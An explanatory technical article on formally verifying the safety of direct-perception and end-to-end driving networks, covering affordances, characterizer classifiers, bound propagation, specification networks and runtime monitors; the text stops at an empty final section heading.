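# Safety verification of direct-perception neural networks for driving

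## What direct-perception networks do and what a safety proof would show

Safety verification of a neural network means trying to prove mathematically that it never gives a forbidden output for any input of a stated kind. Test drives can only sample those inputs. Engineers have tried this kind of proof on direct-perception networks, which take a camera image from a car and output a few numbers that a driving controller needs, such as the distance to the lane centre or the next waypoint (a point on the road for the car to head towards). Any such guarantee refers to an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the driving system has to work. The ODD of a motorway assistant might include divided highways by day and exclude snow.

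### Three ways from image to steering

In *DeepDriving*, Chen, Seff and colleagues (2015) distinguished direct perception from two older designs. They called the industry's usual design mediated perception. In this design, software detects lanes, signs, cars and pedestrians, combines them into a model of the surroundings, and then decides what to do. Chen and colleagues objected that a driver controls only direction and speed, so most of what the software detects doesn't affect the decision. They also noted that a box drawn around a car must still be converted into a distance, which can introduce noise.

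The opposite design, behaviour reflex, dates from the late 1980s. A single network maps the image to a steering angle and learns from recordings of human drivers. These recordings give nearly identical images contradictory labels, because behind a slow car one driver follows, another passes on the left and a third passes on the right. A network that averages the left and right steering angles steers into the car ahead.

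Direct perception lies between the two. The network outputs a few quantities that bear directly on driving, called affordances, and a short hand-written controller turns them into steering and speed. Chen and colleagues tried this in TORCS, a racing game, where 12 hours of human driving gave them 484,815 screenshots and the game engine supplied the true distances. The resulting system drove in the game without a collision, while a behaviour-reflex network that had learned from driving in traffic frequently hit the cars in front. The comparison somewhat favours direct perception, since the behaviour-reflex network had only a little over 80,000 training images.

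### Affordances and the controller that uses them

DeepDriving has 13 affordances. The angle between the car's heading and the direction of the road is always active. Seven apply while the car is in a lane. They are four distances to lane markings and three to the cars ahead in the left, current and right lanes. The remaining five measure the same kinds of distance while the car straddles a marking during a lane change.

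The list suits a motorway in a game that has no intersections, pedestrians or traffic lights. Sun, Vianney and Cao (2019), in *Affordance Learning In Direct Perception for Autonomous Driving*, worked from street-level photographs and chose different affordances, such as heading angle, distance to the next intersection (up to 30 metres), number of lanes, whether there is a bicycle lane, and whether the car faces the wrong way. People have to pick the affordances before training starts, and Sun and colleagues regarded the best choice as an open question. The choice affects safety because a controller of this kind cannot react to something that no affordance describes.

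DeepDriving's steering rule fits on one line:

$$\text{steer} = C \cdot \left(\text{angle} - \frac{\text{dist\_center}}{\text{road\_width}}\right)$$

Here dist_center is the car's offset from the lane's centre line and $C$ is a tuning coefficient. In this example, the offset is positive when the car is left of centre, the angle is positive when the car points to the right of the road's direction, and a positive command turns the wheel left. Suppose the car runs parallel to a road 4 metres wide, half a metre left of centre. The command is $C(0 - 0.5/4) = -0.125\,C$, a gentle turn to the right. If the car already points 0.125 radians (about 7 degrees) to the right, the two terms cancel and the wheel stays straight, as it should, because the car is already heading back to the centre. If the network gets the sign of the offset wrong, the parallel car gets the command $+0.125\,C$ and steers left,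 further from the centre.

The controller sets speed in a similar way. When it decides to slow behind another car, it sets the desired speed to $v_{max}\,(1 - \exp(-\tfrac{c}{v_{max}}\,dist - d))$, where $dist$ is the gap to that car and $c$ and $d$ are calibrated parameters. The desired speed drops as the gap closes, so if the network overestimates the gap, the car goes too fast.

### Where such outputs appear today

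The early verification work centred on a network from Audi. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes it as computing the next waypoint and the orientation for the car to follow. The network was a hot standby, which ran alongside the main system and was ready to take over. The main system was a classical one that first extracted objects and lane markings.

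At least one production design now reverses these roles. NVIDIA's software for the new Mercedes-Benz CLA, presented in January 2026, uses an end-to-end AI system for the core driving and runs a classical safety system in parallel. End-to-end means that one training process optimises the whole path from sensor data to driving decision. Such a system can still produce intelligible intermediate results. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts DeepDriving among the ancestors of today's end-to-end systems and notes that many influential recent ones keep structured intermediate results.

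The model in Waymo's robotaxis, described in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), learns end to end but also outputs objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout, which the company uses for safety checks while the car drives. Understanding AI's newsletter article *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* (December 2025) explains that engineers who know what was in a scene can check whether the perception component found it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) rejects pure pixels-to-steering networks as black boxes and describes a separate onboard layer that tests each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. That layer checks one trajectory at a time on the road, whereas a safety proof would cover a whole set of images before the car drives.

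An intermediate output is worth verifying only if the car acts on it. Guan and colleagues distinguish auxiliary supervision, which is used only during training, from auxiliary interfaces, which remain visible in the deployed system. However, the car may not act on a visible output. For example, the driver-assistance software openpilot includes a network that predicts lane lines, road edges and the lead car, but according to the 2026 release notes for *openpilot 0.11*, these predictions are used only for display, apart from a fallback that uses the lead car. A proof about openpilot's lane-line predictions would therefore not show anything about its steering.

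Research systems still use the classic affordances too, though these don't always come from a direct-perception network. The test vehicle in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) follows a lead car, and its state includes distance to the lane centre, heading relative to the lane and distance to the lead car. It uses separate networks to detect the vehicle in front and the lane. Other systems output a trajectory made up of waypoints. NVIDIA moved PilotNet, its camera-to-steering network, from a steering angle to a trajectory partly because the same angle leads to different paths on different road surfaces and slopes, and partly because a steering angle alone is hard to combine with obstacle detection. Guan and colleagues report that trajectories have since become the dominant output in end-to-end research. Trajectories are convenient for verification because a waypoint,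 such as one two metres to the left, describes a position on the road more directly than a steering angle does.

### The question a proof answers

DeepDriving's evaluation reports average errors of about 0.16 metres for the markings of the current lane and 4.7 metres for the distance to the car ahead in that lane. These averages are useful for comparing networks, but they don't limit how large the error can be on a single image. The test set also covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. DeepDriving uses colour images of 280 by 210 pixels, with 256 levels for each colour value, so the number of possible images has more than 424,000 digits.

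To ask about all inputs at once, one needs a formal description of the network. It is a chain of $L$ layers. Layer $l$ is a function $g^{(l)}$ that takes a list of numbers from the layer before and produces a new list, so after $l$ layers the input image $in$ has become

$$f^{(l)}(in) = g^{(l)}(g^{(l-1)}(\dots g^{(1)}(in)))$$

and $f^{(L)}(in)$ is the final output.

Cheng and colleagues pose the safety question with two further ingredients. The road condition $\varphi$ is a property of the input, and $In_\varphi$ is the set of images that have it. The risk condition $\psi$ describes the forbidden outputs as a list of linear inequalities that hold together. Then:

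*Is there an image $in \in In_\varphi$ such that $f^{(L)}(in)$ satisfies $\psi$?*

The network is safe with respect to $\varphi$ and $\psi$ if no input that satisfies $\varphi$ produces an output that satisfies $\psi$. In the paper's example, $\varphi$ is "the road bends strongly to the right" and $\psi$ is "the output means steer far to the left". For a waypoint network, $\psi$ could be $y \geq 2$, where $y$ is the sideways position of the next waypoint in metres, with left as positive, and the threshold is only illustrative.

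The question is whether a counterexample exists, and the desired answer is no. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, use the same convention. Tools receive the description of a counterexample, and a property holds if nothing fits the description. Other authors state the property positively. For example, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, require that every image in a set of left-turn images lead to an output in a set of left-turn actions. The two forms are logically equivalent, but "satisfiable" in the competition means that a counterexample exists, while in their paper it means that the property holds.

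A "no" would be a strong result because it would hold for every right-hand bend that fits $\varphi$, recorded or not. But it would rule out only outputs that satisfy $\psi$. A network that outputs "straight on" in a sharp right-hand bend takes the car off the road without satisfying $\psi$, so excluding that error needs a second risk condition and a second proof. The result would also cover only one image and one output at a time, and whether the car stays in its lane over many seconds depends on how each output changes the next image.

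### How a computer can bound an output

In most layers of these networks, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then applies an activation function. This function is very often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

Suppose a neuron computes $a = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - 3x_2 + 1)$, and we know only that $x_1$ lies in $[0, 1]$ and $x_2$ in $[0.2, 0.6]$. The sum inside the ReLU is smallest when $x_1$ is at its minimum and $x_2$ at its maximum, which gives $0 - 1.8 + 1 = -0.8$. It is largest in the opposite case, which gives $2 - 0.6 + 1 = 2.4$. After the ReLU, $a$ therefore lies in $[0, 2.4]$, so two evaluations are enough to bound the neuron's output for all of the infinitely many possible inputs. The simplest form of bound propagation repeats this step layer by layer to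 find a range that must contain the network's output. If that range contains no forbidden value, the property holds.

The ranges that interval arithmetic computes can be wider than the true ones. For example, if a second neuron $b = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - 3x_2)$ has the interval $[0, 1.4]$ and the output is $y = a - b$, interval arithmetic gives $y$ the range $[-1.4, 2.4]$. But the two neurons share the same inputs and their weighted sums always differ by exactly 1, so the true range of $y$ is $[0, 1]$. The method can therefore prove that $y$ stays below 3 but not that it stays below 1.5, although both are true.

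Interval propagation is sound, meaning it never declares a false property proved, but it is not complete. Given enough time, a complete method either proves the property or finds a real counterexample. Completeness is possible for ReLU networks because each ReLU has only two modes, passing its input through or outputting zero. Once the mode of every ReLU is fixed, the whole network is a linear function and its output bounds can be computed exactly. But $n$ ReLUs allow up to $2^n$ combinations of modes, or about a million for 20 neurons. Practical complete tools avoid checking most of these combinations, but their running time still grows exponentially in the worst case.

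The 2026 competition included incomplete, exact and unsound tools. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, searches for a counterexample, then tries bound propagation, and answers "unknown" if neither works, so it is incomplete. The tool nnenum refines its bounds until the answer is exact. SobolBox samples the network at many points and can declare a property proved when the sampled outputs look safe, a method its author describes as unsound. The scoring heavily penalized wrong answers: a correct answer earned 10 points, "unknown" earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150. Even a sound algorithm's proof may not hold for the network as it runs, because, as Ladner and colleagues point out, many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, while computers round.

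### The specification obstacle

All of this requires someone to specify a set of inputs for the tool, which is easy for some networks. ACAS Xu, a standard benchmark, is a family of small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. The networks have only five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft, so "the other aircraft is far away" can be written as a single inequality on that input.

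A camera network's inputs are pixels, and no inequality on pixels expresses the condition "the road bends right". A rule that some pixel must be bright because a lane marking passes through it fails if the marking is in shadow, the road is wet, or the camera sits slightly higher. A longer list of linear inequalities would not help much, because if two images satisfy the list, the blend halfway between them does too. A blend of two photographs of right-hand bends is a double exposure, which no camera in normal use will produce. Cheng and colleagues considered it practically impossible to write a condition like "the road bends right" as constraints over the input.

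Verification could instead drop the description and allow every possible image, with each rescaled pixel value ranging freely over $[0, 1]$. It would still need a road condition. Without one, it would check whether the network *ever* outputs "far left", which a good network must do when the road bends left. Even with the road condition, the set contains uniform grey, random speckle and every other pattern that pixels can form. Training never constrained the network's behaviour on these, and some of them will produce the forbidden output. Cheng and colleagues found that verification from this starting point always produced counterexamples that experts rejected because the images (without texture, for instance) were so far from anything seen in practice. Such a counterexample is mathematically correct, but it gives an engineer no reason to change the network and no information about real bends.

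Bound propagation has a different problem, which is that its intervals can become very wide. Suppose a neuron sums 10,000 pixels, half with weight $+0.01$ and half with weight $-0.01$. If every pixel may take any value in $[0, 1]$, the neuron's interval is $[-50, 50]$. In photographs, neighbouring pixels are mostly alike, so if the positive and negative weights alternate, the sum stays close to zero. Bound propagation still passes the wide interval to the next layer, and after several layers the bounds are generally too loose to prove anything.

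Ideally, a safety proof would cover every image that can occur within the ODD, but nobody has a formula for that set either. Much of the earlier research avoided the problem by proving local robustness, which means that the output stays acceptable for all images within a small distance $\delta$ of one given photograph. This doesn't require a definition of a bend, but the proof covers only images close to that photograph, so it doesn't extend to a photograph of the next bend.

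More recent work puts a second network, which generates images, in front of the driving network. Parameshwaran and Wang train a model that compresses driving images into a few numbers and reconstructs images from them, then verify the reconstruction part and the driving network as one combined network. The 2026 competition includes a similar benchmark, in which a generator produces camera images of a car at a chosen distance ahead. Distance is then an ordinary input that a verifier can bound. The weakness is now the generator, because the proof covers only the images it can produce, and real roads may look different. Cheng and colleagues instead trained a small classifier to recognise the road condition from the driving network's late layers.

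### The scale obstacle

Cheng and colleagues described images with millions of pixels and networks that can have millions of neurons. DeepDriving's network was smaller, but two of its later layers have 4,096 neurons each. Every neuron in the first of these layers feeds every neuron in the second, so connecting them takes about 16.8 million weights. According to *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), perception networks now have millions or billions of parameters, but verification generally scales only to networks of modest size.

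The network size that counts as "modest" has grown. The largest network in the 2026 competition, the image classifier VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. Some other large entries are easier than their size suggests, because the image-generating networks reach 68 million parameters but have five free inputs, and another family reaches 67 million with two. The tools attempted networks of these sizes but did not necessarily solve them. Difficulty depends on the breadth of the input set at least as much as on the parameter count. A small neighbourhood of one photograph leaves many ReLUs in a single mode, whereas "all right-hand bends in the ODD" leaves far more of them undecided, and each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases.

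The two obstacles make each other worse, because a whole camera network is hardest to analyse over a set of images broad enough to represent "bends right". Cheng and colleagues responded to both by starting the proof at a late layer rather than at the pixels. At that layer, a few neurons encode what the network has extracted from the image.

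## Stating the road condition with a trained classifier

A person can tell whether the road bends right in any single image, but no formula over pixels picks out the images in which it does. Cheng and colleagues train a classifier, called the characterizer, to reproduce people's answers. Their proof then uses the condition "the characterizer outputs 1" in place of "the road bends right."

### How to build a characterizer

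1. A person labels each training image $in$ with $c = 1$ if it satisfies the road condition $\varphi$ and with $c = 0$ if it doesn't.
2. The engineer picks a late layer $l$ of the driving network, the cut layer, and runs every image through the network up to that point. Each image becomes a list of numbers, $f^{(l)}(in)$.
3. The engineer trains a second network, $h_l^{\varphi}$, to predict the label from that list.
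4. Training is complete only when $h_l^{\varphi}(f^{(l)}(in)) = c$ for every training image, a success rate of 100%.

In the paper's illustration, the characterizer takes the values of five neurons in the seventeenth layer as input, not the pixels. The driving network's output depends on the same five values. A verifier can therefore ignore the earlier layers and search for values that make the characterizer output 1 and the driving network produce a forbidden output.

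A perfect record on the training images leaves open what happens on all the others. Cheng and colleagues close the gap with an assumption they call perfect generalization:

$$h_l^{\varphi}(f^{(l)}(in)) = 1 \iff in \in In_\varphi \qquad \text{for every } in \in \mathbb{R}^{d_0}$$

where $d_0$ is the number of input values. Only one half of this matters for safety. If the characterizer outputs 1 for every right bend, then a proof about everything with output 1 covers every right bend. The other half, that it outputs 1 for nothing else, keeps the proof from failing needlessly. Suppose the characterizer outputs 1 for a sharp left bend. The driving network correctly outputs "far left", and the verifier reports a counterexample that has nothing to do with right bends.

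### Why perfect training accuracy is weak evidence

The assumption of perfect generalization covers every possible list of pixel values, including random speckle, for which the question about the road hardly makes sense. No finite test can establish it; a test can only give a statistical bound. If an engineer draws $n$ right bends independently from the ODD and the characterizer recognises all of them, its true miss rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Showing a miss rate below one in 10,000 would therefore require about 30,000 bends recognised without an error. Consecutive video frames of one bend would not count separately towards this total, because they are not independent draws.

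Success on the training images is weaker evidence still, because late layers have many neurons. In a layer with $d$ neurons, a linear classifier can reproduce any labelling of up to $d + 1$ images, even a random one, unless the images' activation vectors are affinely dependent. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, like those in DeepDriving, that means 4,097 images.

Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) present a tool in *Prophecy* that searches a layer of a network for rules that coincide with some behaviour of the network. Each rule is a short list of thresholds on neuron values. They applied the tool to CLIP, a large network that matches images with captions, using 497 images that each produced 263,168 neuron values. One rule picked out images that CLIP classifies correctly. CLIP correctly classified every training image that satisfied the rule (100% precision), but 67% of the new images that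 satisfied it.

Feature-guided analysis is closely related to the characterizer because it uses the same kind of rule to detect features that people name, such as "pedestrian present". *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (Formica, Gregis and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to handwritten digits and microscope images of lymphoma, and compared the results with those of the original 2023 study. That study used TaxiNet, which tracks the centre line of a runway, and YOLOv4-Tiny, an object detector for driving. All the rules had 100% precision in training. Recall measures what share of the images with the feature the rule detects.

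| Network's task | Average precision on test images | Average recall on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Runway centre line (TaxiNet) | 76.65% | 61.88% |
| Objects in traffic (YOLOv4-Tiny) | 74.25% | 32.13% |
| Handwritten digits | 99.63% | 60.30% |
| Lymphoma types | 99.37% | 46.08% |

The low recall is partly due to the method, which keeps only one rule per feature and so misses images that other rules would detect. A characterizer required to classify every training image correctly should do better. But keeping only one rule doesn't explain the drops between training and test. For TaxiNet's feature "heading towards the centre line", which resembles a driving affordance, recall fell from 83% to 16.5%. More data probably helps with precision, since the runway and traffic studies had only 450 and 4,000 labelled images, while the digit dataset had 60,000 training images.

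More data of the same kind doesn't help if the road condition always appears together with something else. The training data in the Audi study came from one segment of the A9 motorway in Germany, in varying weather and from different lanes. If every right bend on such a segment had a noise barrier beside it, a classifier could learn to detect noise barriers and still reach 100%. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with traffic signs in *Attack logics, not outputs*, since the only octagonal sign is also the only one with the word STOP. They generated 7,227 artificial signs that combine shapes, colours and symbols freely, including a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign. An engineer can't rebuild a motorway this way, but could do something similar in a simulator.

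### Four kinds of image and a guarantee of 99.5%

Cheng and colleagues accept that a real characterizer may make mistakes. They divide all images into four groups, with these probabilities:

| | Road bends right ($in \in In_\varphi$) | Road doesn't bend right ($in \notin In_\varphi$) |
|---|---|---|
| Characterizer outputs 1 | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ |
| Characterizer outputs 0 | $\gamma$ | $1 - \alpha - \beta - \gamma$ |

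The proof covers the top row. The bottom right cell needs no proof because the property doesn't apply to those images. The remaining cell, $\gamma$, covers the right bends that the characterizer misses. The paper concludes that the safety claim holds with probability $1 - \gamma$, provided that the images used to train the characterizer are safe. In particular, the driving network's output must not satisfy the risk condition $\psi$ for any right bend in the training data that the characterizer misses. An engineer can check this by running the network on each missed image. This check can rule out violations on those images, but it doesn't reduce $\gamma$.

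Suppose $\alpha = 0.045$ and $\gamma = 0.005$, so that 5% of all images show a right bend. The guarantee is then $1 - 0.005$, or 99.5%. But the characterizer misses $0.005/0.05$, or 10%, of the right bends, and the proof does not cover those.

Both numbers are correct. Given the proof, at most 0.5% of all images can be right bends with a forbidden output. But the 99.5% counts every straight road and left bend as a success, even though the property cannot be violated there. For example, a useless characterizer that always outputs 0 has $\alpha = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.05$. The verifier finds no counterexample, since nothing makes the characterizer output 1, and the formula still gives 95%. If right bends made up only 1% of images, it would give 99%. The figure therefore looks better when the condition is rarer, and dangerous conditions are often rare.

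The miss rate among right bends, $\gamma/(\alpha + \gamma)$, is more informative. It equals one minus the recall, and is 10% in the example and 100% for the useless characterizer. In the traffic study above, the rule for "pedestrian present" had a recall of 35%, so a proof that relied on it would skip 65% of the images with pedestrians. Both figures depend on how often each kind of road appears in the sample. A characterizer with a low miss rate on one motorway may have a much higher one on mountain roads.

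### A road condition that the late layers have lost

Cheng and colleagues could not build a usable characterizer for some road conditions. When they tried "traffic participants in adjacent lanes" on the Audi network, the trained classifier did little better than random guessing.

Their explanation draws on information bottleneck theory. A network that turns a large image into a few numbers tends to keep the information its output needs and drop the rest. The direction of the bend matters for the next waypoint, so late layers still carry it. A car in the next lane may have no effect on the waypoint, in which case the late layers need not carry information about it. The paper reports no test of this at earlier layers, so a shortage of data or a poor classifier could also be the cause. Still, each layer computes its values from the layer before, so information that one layer drops cannot reappear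 later. If two images, one with a car alongside and one without, produce the same values at the cut layer, any characterizer gives both the same answer and is wrong about one of them.

A characterizer can recognise more conditions at an earlier layer, which carries more of the image, but the proof then has to analyse more of the driving network. A sensible approach is to train the characterizer at several layers, test each version on images it hasn't trained on, and cut the network at the latest layer where it still works. Dankworth and colleagues looked for their concepts in up to three layers of each network, partly because simple visual features may show up early and fade later. Their results varied between networks. On a 0-to-1 scale that combines precision and recall, their classifiers for crossing lines scored 0.91 in VGG-16 and 0.54 in the smaller LeNet-5, both digit-recognition networks.

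A characterizer's failure is also evidence about the driving network. If the cut layer carries no information about the next lane, the output cannot react to traffic there. The network could then satisfy "never move far left when a car is on the left" only by never moving far left. Cheng and colleagues could not prove safety under such conditions and expected more data or deliberately altered images to produce a counterexample. Ignoring the next lane may be acceptable for a network that only keeps its lane, but it would be a serious defect in one that changes lanes.

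### Specification networks that read the image

A separate network that works directly on the pixels doesn't depend on what the driving network has kept. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, call this a specification network. Their example is a network $f$ that turns a front-camera image into one of four commands and has to brake at stop signs. A second network, $g$, detects stop signs. In the authors' Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language (NESAL), the requirement becomes:

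$$\{\vec{x}_1 = \vec{x}_2\}\quad y_1 \leftarrow f(\vec{x}_1) \,\wedge\, y_2 \leftarrow g(\vec{x}_2)\quad \{y_2 = \text{yes} \rightarrow y_1 = \text{decelerate}\}$$

The first bracket is the precondition that both networks receive the same image. The middle part runs the networks and stores their outputs. The last bracket is the requirement that if $g$ detects a stop sign, $f$ commands braking. To check this, the tool writes every neuron of both networks as a constraint and adds the negation of the requirement. It then passes these constraints to an extended version of Marabou, an existing solver for neural networks, which searches for a counterexample.

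A requirement written in NESAL can also exclude the textureless and random images that make proofs over all pixels fail. Xie and colleagues use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs unfamiliar images poorly, so the requirement can be limited to images with a small reconstruction error. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the counterexamples looked like digits with the autoencoder but were often random noise without it.

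The experiments were tiny by the standards of driving. The traffic-sign images had 16 by 16 pixels, and the digit images had 28 by 28, or 14 by 14 in the autoencoder tests. For the property closest to the stop-sign example, "if $g$ detects class $c$, then $f$ outputs $c$", the sign classifier had three hidden layers of 12 neurons each, and the specification network had three of 5 each. Of the study's 2,200 verification tasks, 2,000 varied two thresholds in the autoencoder property. The tool finished all but one task. It proved the stop-sign-like property for every traffic-sign network (50 tasks by the paper's count) and found counterexamples in all the other tasks it finished.

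Xie and colleagues suspect that the 50 proofs succeeded because the sign images had such low resolution. It would help to know how often the specification networks output "yes", because a network that never does makes the property trivially true, like the useless characterizer above. Xie and colleagues stress that they wanted to show that the approach works, not test how well it scales. Scale is still the main obstacle to using it in a car, because the solver has to analyse two complete networks, starting from the pixels. A 16 by 16 sign gave the solver 256 input values, while a DeepDriving image has 176,400. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) argues that solver-based methods of this kind cannot handle high-dimensional inputs and large networks.

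### Concepts from a vision-language model

Characterizers and specification networks both need labelled images for each new condition. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of this labelling by using CLIP, a vision-language model. CLIP turns each image or caption into a list of numbers (512 in this paper), and it is trained to place an image close to captions that fit it. A caption can therefore serve as the description of a concept.

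The vision model under test was ResNet18, an image classifier with ten classes, including truck, car and cat. Mangal and colleagues split it into an encoder $f_{enc}$, which turns an image into 512 features, and a head, a single linear layer that turns features into a class. To compare these features with CLIP's, they learned a map $r(z) = Mz + d$. They chose the matrix $M$ and the vector $d$ to make

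$$\| M f_{enc}(x) + d - g_{enc}(x) \|^2$$

as small as possible on average over the training images $x$, where $g_{enc}$ is CLIP's image encoder. For each concept, such as "metallic" or "ears", they averaged CLIP's vectors for several captions. One concept counts as stronger than another in an image if its vector points in a direction closer to that of $r(f_{enc}(x))$.

A typical property is "if the model outputs *truck*, then *wheels* is stronger than *ears*". The solver searches for features that violate it within a box bounded by the lowest and highest feature values recorded for trucks. The whole problem is linear, because the head and the map are linear and the length of $r(z)$ cancels from both sides of the comparison of directions. Each check took at most a few seconds because the solver never analyses the two large encoders, ResNet18 and CLIP.

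The solver found violations both when the box enclosed all images that the model classified as trucks and when it enclosed only those classified correctly. The violations became smaller when Mangal and colleagues split the trucks into 11 groups with similar neuron patterns and drew a box around each. Two of these boxes had no violations, but each contained only one point. The researchers conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, as with local robustness proofs. They also note that the proofs are sound only relative to the concept map, which accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's features on test images.

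Mangal and colleagues didn't verify any driving properties in that study, and the properties they report start from the output and end with the concept. A road condition needs the opposite order, from "the road bends right" to a limit on the output. They tried some properties in that order but don't report the results. Dankworth and colleagues note that captions are ambiguous and that CLIP can be imprecise about terms with small visual differences, such as circle and octagon. CLIP could have similar difficulty distinguishing a left bend from a right bend, which are mirror images.

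Later work has used these ideas more to find faults than to prove their absence. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, by Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), most of whom had worked on the earlier study, uses the same map to locate the source of ResNet18's errors and to flag likely errors on new images with about 80% accuracy. Dankworth and colleagues train a linear classifier for each concept on a hidden layer of the network under test, instead of using captions. A concept such as "red" then corresponds to a single linear inequality on that layer, which is convenient for a verifier. However, their method searches for small image changes that break a rule such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign", so it can reveal faults but cannot prove that there are none.

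They also used the rule-breaking images for retraining. In one test they gave each class of sign its own small coloured rectangle, so that networks could learn to recognise the rectangle and ignore the sign. Retraining on the rule-breaking images raised one network's score on the original images from 0.13 to 0.94, though retraining on ordinary adversarial images raised it to 0.93. Networks that relied on the rectangles could still obey the rules almost perfectly, because the concepts in the "if" part were never detected.

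### Errors that both networks share

In each of these methods, one unverified network defines what another network has to satisfy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which puts image-generating networks into specifications, calls it an obvious limitation that the guarantee can be only as good as the network in the specification. Xie and colleagues recommend training the specification network on different data, and preferably giving it a different architecture, so the two networks don't share systematic errors. They also suggest that regulators or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply specification networks as a common reference.

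How much this helps depends on whether the two networks fail on the same images. Suppose the characterizer misses 10% of right bends, and the driving network outputs "far left" on some right bends. If the misses are unrelated to the dangerous outputs, the characterizer still recognises about 90% of the dangerous bends. Each of these is a counterexample, so the proof fails. As long as the misses are unrelated, a completed proof is therefore good evidence that the missed bends are safe too. But if the characterizer misses exactly the dangerous bends, the proof succeeds even though up to 10% of right bends lead to "far left". The miss rate alone does not show which case applies.

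A characterizer on a late layer can share the driving network's errors, because it reads that network's own features. For example, a long shadow across the road might make the early layers encode a right bend as a left one. The rest of the network would then output "far left", and the characterizer would output 0 for the same reason. The verifier would leave the image out, and the proof would still go through. The proof can only exclude a narrower fault, in which the early layers encode the bend correctly but the later ones produce the wrong output. Hu and colleagues estimated that about 40% of ResNet18's misclassifications came from the encoder and 60% from the head. For images that an attacker had altered, the encoder's share was about 90%. The shares in a driving network may be quite different, but these figures suggest that many errors could arise before the cut layer.

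A separately trained specification network is less exposed to this problem, but it can still fail on the same images as the driving network. Low sun and worn lane markings make an image hard for any network, and Xie and colleagues did not measure how often their networks failed together. With a separate network, the proof also has to begin at the pixels, which is feasible only for very small networks. The characterizer scales to larger networks because it shares most of the driving network, which is also why it shares that network's errors.

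*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda that Neider co-wrote, proposes using large pretrained models to help write specifications but not trusting them to validate those specifications. Engineers would check the results against the system's observed behaviour. They could check a characterizer in a similar way, without making the proof any larger, by running an independent image classifier over all recorded drives and having people inspect every image on which the two disagree. This would expose many of the missed bends, including those that the driving network itself encodes wrongly, but only on recorded roads.

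## Proving the property from a late layer onward

Once a characterizer replaces the road condition, the safety question no longer involves pixels. Cheng and colleagues therefore start the proof at the cut layer and analyse only the tail, the part of the network from that layer to the output.

### Why the tail is enough

Write $t$ for the tail, so that the network's output for an image is $t(f^{(l)}(in))$. Suppose some image of a right bend led to a forbidden output. Its cut-layer values $v = f^{(l)}(in)$ would then have two properties. The characterizer would output 1 for $v$, because it recognises the bend, and $t(v)$ would satisfy the risk condition $\psi$. If no list of numbers has both properties, no such image can exist. Cheng and colleagues state this as a lemma. The network is safe if there is no

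$$v \in \mathbb{R}^{d_l} \quad \text{such that} \quad h_l^{\varphi}(v) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad t(v) \text{ satisfies } \psi,$$

where $d_l$ is the number of neurons in the cut layer. The argument relies on the characterizer recognising every right bend, but it assumes nothing else about the earlier layers. They can have any size and contain any operation, including operations that no verification tool supports.

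The proof can fail even when the network is safe, because the solver may find a list $v$ with both properties that no image produces. Starting at a late layer is therefore sound but not complete, even if the analysis of the tail is exact.

### Where the features may start

The lemma lets the features take any real value, which usually includes values that no image produces. For example, suppose a tail has two features, $n_1$ and $n_2$, and outputs $n_1 - n_2$. The characterizer outputs 1 when $n_1 + n_2 > 3$, and an output of 2 or more from the tail is forbidden. The values $(100, 0)$ are a counterexample, even if no image pushes either feature above 4. When the tail and the characterizer are both linear, as here, a proof over all real values succeeds only in degenerate cases, such as when the characterizer's score rises exactly as the output falls.

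A second lemma lets the solver search only a set $S$, without losing soundness, if $S$ contains the cut-layer values of every possible input. An engineer can compute such a set by bound propagation, which lets every pixel range over $[0,1]$ and calculates the resulting ranges layer by layer up to the cut. In the miniature this might give $[0,4]$ for each feature. In a real camera network the ranges are usually far too wide, as with the neuron that sums 10,000 pixels. Sharper arithmetic would only partly help, because even the exact set of reachable values includes those that random speckle produces. The characterizer was never trained on speckle, so its output for those values is arbitrary.

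In practice Cheng and colleagues use a recorded feature set, $\tilde{S}$. To build it, the engineer runs the training images through the network, records the cut-layer values and encloses them in a simple region. In the paper's illustration, one neuron's recorded range is $[-0.1, 0.6]$, bounded by its smallest and largest values on the training images. A proof over $\tilde{S}$ establishes more than a test on the training images would, because the region also contains infinitely many lists of values that no training image produced.

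The proof is conditional. The solver shows that no image whose cut-layer values lie in $\tilde{S}$ and for which the characterizer outputs 1 produces an output that satisfies $\psi$. This makes the network safe on every right bend in the ODD only if every such bend produces values inside $\tilde{S}$. The training images can't guarantee this, since a bend at dusk might push the neuron described above to 0.7. In what Cheng and colleagues call assume-guarantee verification, the engineer assumes that the values stay inside $\tilde{S}$, and a runtime monitor warns when they leave it. The engineer also assumes that the characterizer recognises every right bend, but no monitor checks this because nobody labels the images while the car drives.

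### Why ranges alone are too loose

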